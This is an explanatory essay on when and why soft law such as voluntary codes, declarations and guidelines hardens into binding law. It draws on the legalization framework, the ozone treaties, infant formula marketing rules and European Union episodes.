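# When and why soft law becomes hard law

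## Soft law, hard law and what counts as hardening

Soft law consists of written norms that guide conduct but are not legally binding, or are only weakly so, such as codes of conduct, declarations, guidelines and industry pledges. Hard law consists of legally binding rules that are precise enough to apply and that courts or agencies can interpret and enforce. Hardening is when a norm moves towards hard law, whether by statute, regulation, treaty or stronger enforcement. Legislatures have turned some voluntary codes into statutes, most recently a few of the commitments made by developers of the most advanced AI systems, while other codes have stayed voluntary for decades. Softening is the reverse, when governments weaken or delay binding rules or replace them with voluntary ones.

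### The basic terms

*The Highway Code*, the official guide to road use in England, Scotland and Wales, contains both hard and soft law. It marks legal requirements with the word "MUST" and cites the legislation behind each. A driver who breaks one of these rules commits an offence and risks a fine, penalty points, disqualification or, in the worst cases, prison. Other rules use "should", and nobody faces prosecution merely for ignoring them. At a zebra crossing, for example, drivers must give way to pedestrians already on the crossing (hard law) and should give way to those waiting to cross (soft law).

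A voluntary code is a set of commitments that firms adopt without a legal duty to do so. Industry Canada's *Summary of the Symposium on Voluntary Codes* (1996) gives a fuller definition, in which the commitments are written and standardised, stand outside any legislative regime, and are applied by all signatories in the same way. In British advertising outside television and radio, for example, the industry writes the code and pays for the system. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent body that the industry set up, investigates complaints and rules on whether an advertiser should change or withdraw an advertisement.

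The same body also handles television and radio advertisements, but its authority over them comes from a different source. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has a statutory responsibility for broadcast standards. According to the ASA's *Self-regulation and co-regulation*, Ofcom contracted the daily work out to the ASA in 2004, but it still signs off major changes to the broadcast code and can act against broadcasters whom the ASA refers to it. This is co-regulation, in which industry and public authorities jointly write or apply the rules, usually within a legal framework. The EU's institutions made the same distinction in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003). In co-regulation, a legislative act entrusts its objectives to recognised private parties, whereas in self-regulation those parties adopt guidelines among themselves and for themselves.

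Scholars have never agreed on a definition of soft law, according to the Peace Palace Library's legal research guide. Some lawyers reject the term because they think a rule either binds or does not. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, use bindingness to separate soft law from hard law, but they treat soft law as a spectrum from just short of a full treaty to mere political statements. An older, broader usage, found in *A Framework for Understanding "Soft Law"* (Gruchalla-Wesierski, 1984), also includes binding rules so vague that each state decides for itself what it owes, such as a treaty duty to "consult".

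Much of this disagreement comes from looking at a rule at different stages. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, observe that a judge has to decide whether an instrument is binding or not, while the people who negotiate it can vary its legal force, the precision of its wording and the powers of any outside body to apply it. The negotiators' view is more useful for studying how codes change. If a legislature replaces a detailed code with a vague statute and appoints nobody to enforce it, a judge would treat the rule as binding, but on the negotiators' view it has only partly hardened.

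### What hardening can look like

The simplest form of hardening is a statute that copies the code. How easily a legislature can do this depends on how precise the code is, as Gruchalla-Wesierski noted of international codes of conduct. Even a faithful copy forces decisions that the code's drafters could leave open. Guruparan (2021), in *Influence of soft law grows in international governance*, lists some of them: where to draw the legal line, how to define the key concepts, and how much flexibility to give up for certainty. Firms can sign a promise to take "appropriate care" and each mean something different by it, but a court that has to fine one of them needs a single meaning.

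So the statute often ends up stricter or weaker than the code, and weaker statutes are common. The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks how closely national laws match one international code, which restricts the marketing of infant formula and other substitutes for breast milk. Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) reports that 146 of 194 member states had put at least some of the code into law in 2024. Of those 146, only 33 had laws substantially aligned with the code, 40 had moderately aligned laws, and 73, or half, were in the lowest grade, with only some provisions enacted. The remaining 48 member states had no legal measures.

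Guidelines can also become the basis for a treaty. Guruparan describes an attempt still in progress, which concerns the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard for how companies should prevent and address human rights harms. By mid-2021 states had held six rounds of negotiation on a binding treaty in the same field, while France and Germany had already passed their own statutes. A treaty binds the states that join it, but in many countries it applies to firms only after the national legislature has acted, so this route may need two acts of lawmaking where a domestic statute needs one. A soft norm can also harden into customary international law without a treaty, though more slowly, if enough states come to treat it as an obligation.

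The form of hardening that is easiest to overlook leaves the code voluntary but changes the consequences of breaking it. Industry Canada's symposium covered several ways this happens. A company or government purchaser can make adherence to a code a term of its contracts, so that a breach of the code is also a breach of contract. A court can use an industry's code as the standard for deciding whether a firm took reasonable care, including in criminal cases that depend on due diligence. *The Highway Code* works this way by design, because courts may consider a breach of a "should" rule when they decide who was liable for a crash. Industry Canada's later leaflet, *Voluntary Codes* (1998), warned firms that failure to comply with a code could lead to regulatory or civil liability.

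Non-binding texts can also affect the meaning of binding ones. Guzman and Meyer compare soft law to the committee reports that accompany bills in the US Congress. These reports are not law, but courts routinely consult them when interpreting the statute. In all these cases the text of the norm stays the same and no legislator votes, so counting statutes will miss this kind of hardening.

### Harder is not the same as stricter

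At a zebra crossing, the binding rule protects pedestrians on the crossing, while the advisory rule extends to those still waiting at the kerb. The advisory rule is therefore more demanding, even though it has less legal force. A rule's legal force is separate from how much conduct it calls for, so a change in one is little evidence of a change in the other.

In a hypothetical industry of twenty firms, ten sign a code under which each will pay for an outside safety test every year and publish the results. Parliament later passes a law requiring all twenty to file a short summary of their internal tests. The norm has hardened, because an agency can now fine a firm that files nothing. But the law requires less than the ten signatories had promised, though it is stricter than anything the other ten faced before.

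Whether the public is better off depends on facts outside either text. If only four signatories ever kept the promise, the law would replace four published outside tests with twenty summaries, unless those four continued their tests. They could do so, because a statute can set a minimum standard without abolishing a code. British advertisers, for example, describe their own code as a layer of rules on top of the law.

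Soft law may lose some of its content when it becomes hard law. Shaffer and Pollack report a common argument for soft law, that states can agree to more ambitious terms when they need not worry about enforcement, but bargain long and hard over terms that will bind them. This argument about states also applies readily to firms. A company may sign a generous pledge because breaking it would have few consequences, then oppose the same wording in a bill that would fine violators.

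High compliance with the resulting law does not prove its worth either. Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, distinguish compliance, which means that behaviour matches the rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. A statute that requires firms to do what they already do will have perfect compliance but no effect. Still, the content of a law can matter a good deal. The latest survey of infant formula laws, WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), links closer legal alignment with the code to higher rates of exclusive and continued breastfeeding. This is a correlation, and it may arise because governments that care about breastfeeding both pass stronger laws and promote it in other ways.

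### Why a code appears, why firms obey it and why law replaces it

Accounts of voluntary codes tend to mix up three questions: what first prompts a code, what keeps firms complying and improving afterwards, and why law replaces the code. Participants at the Ottawa symposium distinguished the first two, but the third needs its own explanation.

In advertising, for example, the industry says it added its own rules partly to make further laws unnecessary, which helps explain why the code exists. Advertisers comply partly because the ASA can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the local authorities that enforce consumer law, and most firms would rather avoid that. Neither fact explains when Parliament would replace this arrangement with legislation.

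One cause can bear on all three questions and have a different effect in each. A minister's threat to legislate may lead firms to write a code. If the threat stays credible, it may also make them comply with the code, which gives the minister less reason to legislate. Evidence that a threat produced a code is therefore weak evidence that it would have produced a law. Scandals are similarly ambiguous, because public anger can lead an industry to write a new code or a legislature to introduce a bill.

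A statute can also replace a voluntary code that its signatories follow. Firms that never signed can undercut those that did, and Industry Canada's summary recommends regulation as a useful reinforcement in that situation. The signatories may then welcome a statute or ask for one.

A code's origin, compliance with it and its replacement each require different evidence. Explaining the origin requires evidence of what the founders feared or wanted at the time. Assessing compliance requires data on conduct, collected over years and preferably by someone other than the firms. Replacement is a decision by a legislature or a group of states, so explaining it requires comparing the occasions when they acted with those when they did not.

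### Testing a claim about a trigger

A trigger is an event or finding that raises the chance that binding law will replace a voluntary code. Examples might include a disaster or a published report that firms are breaking their promises. Researchers can become confident in wrong conclusions if they look for triggers in the natural way, by collecting codes that became law and checking what happened shortly before. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain.

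*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives a worked example. Scholars of economic development had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, usually Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled labour movements, and many scholars concluded that this helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 across a much larger set of developing countries, including slow growers, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The pattern disappeared, with repression accounting for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth and the slope slightly negative. Governments in stagnant economies had repressed labour just as often, but the earlier studies had not examined them.

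Anyone who studies codes can make the same mistake. Suppose there are forty voluntary codes, an invented figure, and we suspect that a scandal triggers hardening.

| | Law followed | No law followed | Share that became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| No scandal | 2 | 6 | 25% |

Eight of the ten codes that became law had a scandal, but so did 24 of the 30 that stayed voluntary. A code therefore had the same one-in-four chance of becoming law with or without a scandal. A researcher who reads only the histories of the ten codes that became law would miss this and may well conclude that scandals produce legislation. If 38 codes without a scandal had stayed voluntary, instead of 6, the chance of law without a scandal would be 2 in 40, or 5 per cent, and codes with a scandal would be five times as likely to become law. The ten codes that became law would be the same in both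 cases, so studying them alone, however carefully, can't show whether codes with a scandal are more likely to become law.

The 24 codes that faced a scandal and stayed voluntary also show that a scandal is not enough to turn a code into law. Whatever separates them from the eight that became law may be the missing condition. Showing that scandals matter at all requires the codes in the bottom row too.

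Filling in the table takes judgement, because it should include only cases where law was a real possibility. If most of those 38 quiet codes dealt with matters that no legislature would ever take up, the fivefold difference would be an artefact of including them. The outcome also needs a definition. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, found that disputes about selection bias often come down to disagreement over what the outcome is and which cases make a fair comparison. For the infant formula code, 75 per cent of countries count as successes if any legal measure is enough, and 17 per cent if the law must be substantially aligned with the code. A supposed trigger might predict one of these outcomes and be unrelated to the other.

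Researchers also have to search for triggers equally hard in both columns. People tend to write the history of a law that passed and name the scandal behind it, whereas a scandal that produced no law may be recorded only in old newspapers. Even a complete table can mislead, because it leaves out every other influence. Geddes cautioned that her own test could not disprove the link between labour repression and growth, since control variables might reveal a relationship that the simple comparison missed. A table can also show a link where scandals have no effect. Large industries, for instance, may have both more scandals and more legislation, in which case size would produce the pattern even if no scandal ever changed a vote. Comparing the same industry across several countries is one way to check.

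## Measuring how hard a rule is: obligation, precision and delegation

A count of statutes treats every statute as equally hard and misses codes that gain legal force in other ways. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a finer measure, defining legalization as the degree to which a rule system has three properties. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how far third parties, such as courts or agencies, may interpret, apply and enforce it.

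The framework mainly concerns agreements between states, but its model of hard law is a national statute, such as an act of the US Congress that caps emissions of a pollutant. The act is binding on US residents, and its requirements are clear. Courts interpret it, and an agency fills in and enforces the details. Obligation, precision and delegation each vary by degree, and drafters can in principle combine any level of one with any level of the others.

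### The three properties

Obligation determines what an injured party can do after a breach. Under a treaty, a state can bring a legal claim, seek reparation and, within limits, retaliate, for example by withdrawing trade concessions. The two sides then have to argue from the text, purpose and history of the rule, and cannot appeal to national interest alone. Under a non-binding declaration, the state can complain and apply political pressure but has no legal claim.

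Abbott and colleagues distinguish six levels of obligation. The highest is an unconditional duty in a text clearly meant to be binding. The treaty on diplomatic relations, for instance, protects an embassy's archives at any time and in any place. The second level covers "political treaties", which are formally binding although states expect one another to drop them if circumstances change. The third covers duties with conditions or escape clauses. Most arms control agreements, for example, let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The fourth covers duties only to try, such as the duty of International Monetary Fund members to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. The fifth covers recommendations from bodies without law-making power. The lowest covers texts that expressly deny any intention to create law, as the 1992 UN principles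 on forests do in their title.

Mandatory wording alone is therefore poor evidence of obligation. The UN General Assembly has issued many declarations that use the language of duty, although it has no formal power to legislate. Similarly, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 94 "must" requirements in governments' AI policies and found most of them outside hard law.

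A precise rule leaves little room for reasonable people to disagree about what it requires. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, from standards, such as a ban on reckless driving. A legislature that sets a speed limit decides in advance which conduct is unacceptable, whereas a ban on reckless driving leaves a court to decide afterwards on the facts of each case. Precision ranges from rules that raise only narrow questions of interpretation to provisions so general that nobody can tell whether a party has complied. Abbott and colleagues cite a North American labour agreement that obliges governments to "provide for high labor standards".

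How much vagueness matters depends on who interprets the rule. The Sherman Act, a US competition statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and American courts have made the meaning of that phrase increasingly precise, case by case. Few international agreements have a court that can do the same, so states usually interpret their own obligations. A voluntary code has the same weakness if it names no outside judge.

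Delegation has two scales, one for settling disputes and one for making and carrying out rules. The lowest level for disputes is plain political bargaining. In mediation and conciliation, an outsider helps the parties reach a settlement but can't impose one, while an arbitrator's decision may or may not bind them. The highest level is a court that issues binding decisions, hears private complainants directly and can supplement the rules. The scale for rule-making starts with a forum where states negotiate. It rises through recommendations, public monitoring and technical standards to an agency that can issue binding regulations and enforce them.

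Outside television and radio, British advertising rules impose little legal obligation but give the ASA a good deal of delegated authority. Abbott and colleagues say that in international affairs, court-like powers almost never accompany rules with little legal force. The ASA is only a partial exception, because it relies on Trading Standards for legal action.

### Eight combinations and their order

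Scoring each property as simply high or low gives eight combinations.

| Row | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property |
| II | High | Low | High | Original European competition rules |
| III | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, the 1992 UN programme on environment and development |
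| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act, a 1975 East–West accord |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Balance of power between states |

The rows run roughly from most to least legalized, with the most weight on obligation, then delegation, then precision. Abbott and colleagues call obligation "peculiarly important" without defending this at length, but legal claims and remedies all depend on obligation. They rank delegation above precision because a court can clarify a vague rule, but even a precisely worded rule can't supply a court. The original European competition rules were mostly vague, but judgments and later regulations built a detailed body of law on them. Many arrangements of this type are therefore almost as hard as those in row I.

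With invented weights of 4 points for high obligation, 3 for high delegation and 2 for high precision, the table's rows score 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, which matches their order. If high obligation is worth 6 points instead, the Vienna Convention scores 6 and Agenda 21 still scores 5, so they change places. Whether a vague treaty is harder than a detailed declaration therefore depends on how much more weight obligation gets than the other two dimensions, which the framework doesn't specify.

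Abbott and colleagues make the same point about these two rows and warn readers not to treat the table "as a strict ordering". The scoring is also crude, because the table has only two grades. Delegation under Agenda 21 is graded "high", but it is moderate, since the UN agencies that help to carry out the agenda have administrative tasks and no judicial powers. The article's text describes the Helsinki Final Act as "moderately precise", but the table has no middle grade for it.

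A rule that gains on one property and loses on none has become harder, however the properties are weighted. Trade-offs are more difficult to classify. For example, when a detailed voluntary code becomes a vague statute with nobody to enforce it, obligation rises and precision falls, which moves the rule from row VII to row V. This counts as hardening in the framework because obligation has more weight, but separate scores for each property would also show that the rule had become vaguer.

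### How the ozone rules hardened

The rules on protecting the ozone layer gained the three properties at different times. In March 1985 states adopted the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, which binds every state that joins and permits no reservations. Its main duty is vague. Parties must take "appropriate measures", within their means and capabilities, against harm from changes to the ozone layer. They must adopt policies to control an activity only "should it be found" that it has, or is likely to have, adverse effects. An annex lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals, among the substances that might alter the ozone layer, but the treaty sets no limit on them.

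Delegation was low as well. If two parties disagree about the Convention, they must first negotiate, and they may then ask a third party to mediate. The International Court of Justice or an arbitrator can make a binding decision only if both sides have accepted the same procedure. Otherwise, either side can call for a conciliation commission, whose award is only a recommendation. However, the Convention did let its members add harder rules through protocols, which are further treaties adopted by their conference.

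Two years later, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set numerical limits. Each party had to keep its annual consumption of the main CFCs to no more than the 1986 level from mid-1989, 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with the amount of each chemical multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential.

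Suppose a country consumed 100 weighted units in 1986. If it produces 60 units in the year from July 1998, imports 20 and exports 30 to other parties, its consumption is 60 + 20 − 30 = 50, which is exactly the limit. No such calculation is possible for the Convention's "appropriate measures". The Protocol is nearly as exact about its exceptions, such as a ten-year delay for developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person.

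Obligation stayed high and precision rose, but delegation stayed low. The Montreal Protocol only required the parties to approve, at their first meeting, a procedure for handling noncompliance. According to Victor's *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (1996), the United States had proposed an elaborate procedure late in the negotiations, but the negotiators had neither the time nor the consensus to work out the details.

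One of the Protocol's provisions fits the framework awkwardly. A two-thirds majority of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, provided it represents at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds even the parties that voted against it, although this isn't delegation in the strict sense because no third party takes part.

An interim version of the noncompliance procedure created a five-member Implementation Committee, which began work in 1990. The parties adopted the final version in Copenhagen in November 1992, at the meeting covered by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in its *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). Under the rules in UNEP's *Annex IV*, a party can report another party's failings or its own difficulties to a committee of ten governments. The committee seeks an "amicable solution" and may make recommendations, but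 the full meeting of the parties decides what to do. The parties also kept final authority to interpret the Protocol, as UNEP's *Decision IV/5* records. They had therefore delegated a little more authority than before, but far less than a court would have.

Even so, the committee had some influence. In the period Victor reviewed, which ran to the end of 1995, most of its cases concerned missing data. It invited explanations from 16 parties that persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. When Mauritania still supplied no baseline figures, the committee recommended withdrawing the status that made the country eligible for the Protocol's fund, and Mauritania sent the figures within days. Victor thought that funding for data collection had improved compliance in developing countries even more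 than the committee had.

When Victor wrote, no state had used the formal dispute procedures of a multilateral environmental treaty, although some of those procedures rank higher on the delegation scale than the committee. A delegation score measures what third parties are allowed to do, which can differ greatly from what they actually do.

### Precise promises without legal force

Many voluntary codes start with detailed commitments but no legal force. The framework's best-known example of this combination is the CSCE's *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975). The 35 participants in the conference that produced it included the United States, the Soviet Union and most of Europe. They signalled that the accord was not legally binding by specifying that it was not eligible for registration with the UN, a usual formality for treaties. They also gave outside bodies little authority over it.

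The Vienna Convention was already legally binding but lacked precision, whereas an accord like Helsinki would need obligation to become hard law. States can sometimes add obligation to existing guidelines. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues, in the *Introduction* to the journal issue that contained the framework, cite voluntary UN guidelines on hazardous pesticides and chemicals that later became binding treaties. In human rights law, several properties changed at once. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and not very precise. A later treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, added binding duties, fuller definitions and modest institutions to oversee them.

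These histories all count as hardening, but they may have different causes. For example, new scientific evidence might help states agree on a numerical limit without making them more willing to accept a court's jurisdiction. Anyone who claims that an event hardens rules should therefore specify which property it affects.

### What the framework leaves out

The definition of legalization deliberately excludes how demanding a rule is, because legal force and strictness are separate. More precise rules are not necessarily more demanding either. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. If told to "drive slowly", they might slow to 40, taking it to mean ten below their usual speed, while a limit of 55 would not slow them down.

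The definition also excludes compliance and effects. If a rule had to be obeyed to count as hard, the claim that hard law improves compliance would be true by definition, and no study could test it.

The framework describes hardening but does not explain it. It can record that the ozone rules moved from row V to row III between 1985 and 1987, but not why states acted then. Abbott and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They use comparative statics, which compares situations under different conditions without tracing how one turns into another, and they consider it unsuitable for studying change over time. They observe that non-binding declarations can gradually shape states' behaviour and expectations and so lead to harder agreements, but they do not say when this will happen.

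The framework also doesn't imply that rules naturally get harder. Goldstein and colleagues reject the view that legalization is inevitable or superior to other arrangements. Over the decades, the ozone rules hardened, the international whaling rules stayed at about the same level of legalization while their substance changed, and exchange-rate rules softened as governments moved from fixed to floating rates. The three scores can define the outcome to be explained, but explaining what triggers it requires a separate theory.

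### Is this too narrow a view of law?

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, objected that the framework covers only law's formal, institutional side, and suggested calling its subject "legal bureaucratization". They thought the framework's most obvious omission was customary law. The law on self-defence, for instance, rests partly on customary rules that operate alongside the UN Charter.

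They also doubted that precision and delegation are defining features of law. States often settle maritime boundaries under a loose principle of "equity", yet compliance in this area is strong. Outside Europe, human rights law influences governments without compulsory courts. The properties may even work against each other, since states that fear detailed and inflexible rules may refuse to join an agreement.

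Finnemore and Toope objected mainly to how the framework treats obligation. It identifies a legal obligation by the procedures and arguments that the obligation brings into play. They considered this circular because it does not explain why anyone feels bound. Their own explanation was legitimacy, meaning that people are more likely to feel bound by rules that are public, clear, fairly stable and possible to follow, especially if officials obey the rules too and those subject to them helped write them. On this view, soft law is still forming, and how states treat it helps determine what it becomes. This could help explain why soft law hardens, though their comment did not test the idea.

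Finnemore and Toope's evidence included a study by Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink of human rights in Latin America, published in the same journal issue as the framework. Of the three areas it covered, the law on torture was the most legalized and had the worst compliance, while democratic governance was the least legalized and had the best. Finnemore and Toope accepted that this would not matter if legalization was only meant as a descriptive concept. But they thought that a concept intended to guide research should be revised when its predictions fail.

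The journal issue's editors, including Goldstein, replied with a joke adapted from Mark Twain that proposing new concepts is admirable, and that telling others what is wrong with theirs is also admirable and much less trouble. Abbott and colleagues had already given a more substantial defence in the original article, where they called their definition a working one for empirical research and declined to settle what law is.

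That defence is adequate for most work on voluntary codes, because a measure of hardness doesn't have to explain why people obey. The point about custom is harder to dismiss because it affects the measurement itself. A norm that becomes binding through practice may have no single text to score and no clear date of change. The scores also don't reflect court decisions that adopt an industry's code as the test of reasonable care, so researchers would have to read the judgments to find them.

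## Why governments and firms start with soft law, and when the reasons run out

In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars behind the legalization framework, proposed an explanation of why governments choose soft rules when they could write harder ones. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise the argument, a binding agreement makes promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences, and a court can fill the gaps that negotiators leave. States therefore tend to choose hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and cheating would be both tempting and harmful. They choose softer rules when hard law would be too burdensome.

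### Four reasons to choose soft law

Contracting costs, the time and effort it takes to reach an agreement and get it approved, rise with the number of parties and the difficulty of ratification at home. A non-binding text avoids much of this. Competition regulators, for example, often sign information-sharing memoranda with their foreign counterparts, generally without seeking their governments' formal approval for a binding agreement. Hard law becomes more attractive when the stakes are large enough to justify the effort, or when an existing code has settled the definitions that negotiators would otherwise argue over.

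Guzman and Meyer doubt that ratification explains much about why governments choose soft law. Most governments face no real legal check on their power to make international commitments. Even a US president can often avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by using another type of binding agreement.

Sovereignty costs are the control a state gives up over its own decisions, and they matter most on sensitive subjects. Firms can lose similar control. A company that signs a voluntary code still decides how to apply it to its own products, whereas under a statute a regulator may make that decision. Drafters can reduce this loss of control by adding exceptions or escape clauses. A state or firm may also accept the loss once it cares more about restraining its rivals than about its own freedom.

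Uncertainty is another reason to start with soft law. Negotiators may not know how serious a problem is or which rule would solve it, and soft law lets them learn before they commit. For example, the UN issued voluntary guidelines on pesticides and chemicals in 1985 and 1987, which led to a binding convention only in 1998, according to a summary on Dominic Ricottone's wiki of Abbott and Snidal's article *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. Better information usually favours hard law, because the parties can write a rule that they expect to keep. But it can also reveal exactly who will lose under the rule, and so create new opposition.

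Finally, soft law helps parties with different interests to compromise. The same summary cites export controls on strategic goods. In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee of Western allies. Governments accepted much softer rules in exchange for wider participation, with twice as many members as before. Hard law becomes more likely if interests converge, or if the keenest parties can compensate the reluctant ones or go ahead without them.

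Any one of these reasons may be enough to keep a rule soft. Better science, for instance, will not produce a treaty if governments still refuse to give up control. Soft law also has a practical advantage at the international level, because companies and campaign groups can take part in making it. Only states can join a treaty, as Guruparan points out.

### When penalties destroy value

Guzman and Meyer asked why states routinely leave important final agreements unenforceable when large businesses seldom do. One of their four answers, loss avoidance, depends on what happens after a breach. When a company breaks a contract, a court can order it to pay damages to the other party, so the two together lose nothing. A state that breaks a treaty usually loses reputation instead, which makes its future promises less valuable, and its partner does not gain what it loses. Retaliation, such as a higher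 tariff, hurts both sides.

Breaking a treaty carries a heavier penalty than breaking a non-binding accord. A treaty therefore deters some breaches, but each breach that still happens destroys more value. Suppose two states expect 100 occasions when one of them must keep a promise (the figures are invented). Each kept promise is worth 10 to the pair. A broken promise is worth nothing, and the offender also loses 2 in reputation under a non-binding accord or 8 under a treaty. The states would keep 80 of the promises under either instrument. They would break the other 20 under a non-binding accord, so the choice between the two instruments depends on how many of those breaches a treaty would prevent.

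| Joint value to the two states | Treaty prevents 12 of the 20 breaches | Treaty prevents 4 of the 20 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binding accord | 80 × 10 − 20 × 2 = 760 | 80 × 10 − 20 × 2 = 760 |
| Treaty | 92 × 10 − 8 × 8 = 856 | 84 × 10 − 16 × 8 = 712 |

Each breach that the treaty prevents gains the pair 12, the 10 from cooperation plus the penalty of 2 they avoid. Each breach it fails to prevent loses them an extra 6. The treaty is therefore worth having only if it prevents at least 7 of the 20 breaches.

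The example also shows why states might soften a treaty. If circumstances change so that states will break it more often whatever the penalty, the pair can move from the middle column to the right-hand one, where they would do better to make the agreement non-binding.

If the offender paid its 8 in damages to the other state, the pair would lose nothing from the penalty, and the treaty would be worth 920 or 840, making it better in both columns. This limits how far the theory applies to voluntary codes, because a fine under a domestic statute is also largely a transfer, from the firm to the treasury. Avoiding losses may explain why an industry prefers a code, since its members would pay the fines and receive none of the money, but it gives a legislature much less reason to prefer one.

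### Rules that need to change, and rules that need a gloss

Guzman and Meyer's "delegation theory" gives a reason to use soft law for rules that may soon be out of date. Delegation here means letting a leading state revise the rules, whereas in the legalization framework it means giving authority to a court or agency. Formal renegotiation often requires every party's consent, so a single holdout can block an improvement. Under soft law, a state can openly break the old rule with modest consequences and invite the others to follow.

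The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 member states set non-binding guidelines on nuclear exports, formed in response to India's nuclear test in 1974. Its guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal to allow such trade without first consulting the group. Other members criticised the move, but in September 2008 the group accepted the deal.

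Under the theory, states choose soft law only if they doubt that today's rule will suit future conditions, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and expect one state or a small group to lead. Hard law becomes more attractive once the rule no longer needs revision, or once rival leaders start trying to change it in conflicting ways. Ordinary cheating also has milder consequences under soft law, so the expected improvements to the rule have to outweigh the harm from any extra cheating.

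Some soft law only coordinates behavior. The 27 members of a Paris agreement on port inspections follow common procedures for checking ships and have little reason to depart from them. Guzman and Meyer admit that they have no general theory of why states choose soft or hard law in such cases, though a treaty would make more sense if members expected to be tempted to cheat later.

In Guzman and Meyer's remaining explanation, soft law comes after hard law, the reverse of the usual order. The judgments of international courts normally bind only the parties to the case, but other states treat them as guidance on what the underlying rule requires. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that a state may join in defending an ally only if the ally has suffered an armed attack. The judgment influenced how all states understand the law of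 self-defence. Guzman and Meyer call such rulings "international common law". States that want deeper cooperation can create a court to produce them, and so influence countries that would never have agreed to a stricter treaty.

### Soft law as a rival to hard law

These explanations mostly assume that the parties want a bargain that benefits them all. Shaffer and Pollack object that states also fight over how to divide the benefits. A state may promote a soft rule elsewhere to undermine a binding one it dislikes, or seek binding law to override a soft norm it dislikes.

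They expect this rivalry when states disagree sharply about who gains and who loses, and when several international bodies also have overlapping authority over the subject, with none in overall charge. If states disagree little, soft and hard law tend to build on each other, although overlapping bodies may still have trouble coordinating. If states disagree sharply but there is only one body, a dissatisfied state has a motive to undermine the rules but few opportunities.

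Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules favoured the American position that import restrictions need a scientific risk assessment. The EU therefore promoted the Biosafety Protocol, a separate treaty that supports a more precautionary approach. It is legally binding, but softer than WTO law because it relies much less on third parties to settle disputes. Its preamble states that the Protocol does not change states' existing treaty rights, but also that it is not subordinate to other treaties, so both sides could claim a partial victory.

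The United States and the EU also fought over the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that issues voluntary food standards. Under a WTO agreement that took effect in 1995, a country that follows a Codex standard is presumed to comply with trade law. That year the United States forced a vote on standards for growth hormones in beef and won by 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. It then brought a WTO complaint against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. Governments began sending diplomats and trade officials to Codex meetings alongside the food experts. On one committee, the number of such delegates rose from 10 in 1992 to 41 in 2001.

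The Codex standards remained voluntary on paper, but their link to the WTO had hardened them, and Codex lost much of the informality that had made agreement easier. Shaffer and Pollack argue that WTO law softened in turn, because its tribunals looked for ways to avoid deciding the substance of the dispute. A single dispute in which both conditions were present cannot show what happens without them. But Shaffer and Pollack also describe areas where the United States and the EU agreed and hard and soft law complemented each other.

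### Hardening and softening in the European Union

In the European Union, researchers can compare episodes of hardening and softening under broadly the same institutions. Saurugger and Terpan (2019), in *Explaining the transformations of law*, studied EU rules on economic governance, migration and cybersecurity. They placed each rule on a scale from soft to hard by how binding and how enforceable it was. They tested four possible causes of hardening: a severe crisis, poor implementation of existing rules, pressure from EU institutions and pressure from large member states. They measured the severity of each crisis by giving it 1 or 2 points each for threat, surprise and urgency, for a total of 3 to 6.

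| Episode | Crisis score | Position of France and Germany | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget rules, 2002–05 | 3 | Both resisted strict rules | Softening |
| Budget rules, from 2009 | 6 | Both supported harder rules | Hardening |
| Migration, from 2015 | 6 | Both supported sharing responsibility for asylum seekers | Mostly new soft law |
| Cybersecurity, from 2007 | 4 | France in favour, Germany reluctant | Soft law, then binding directives in 2013 and 2016 |

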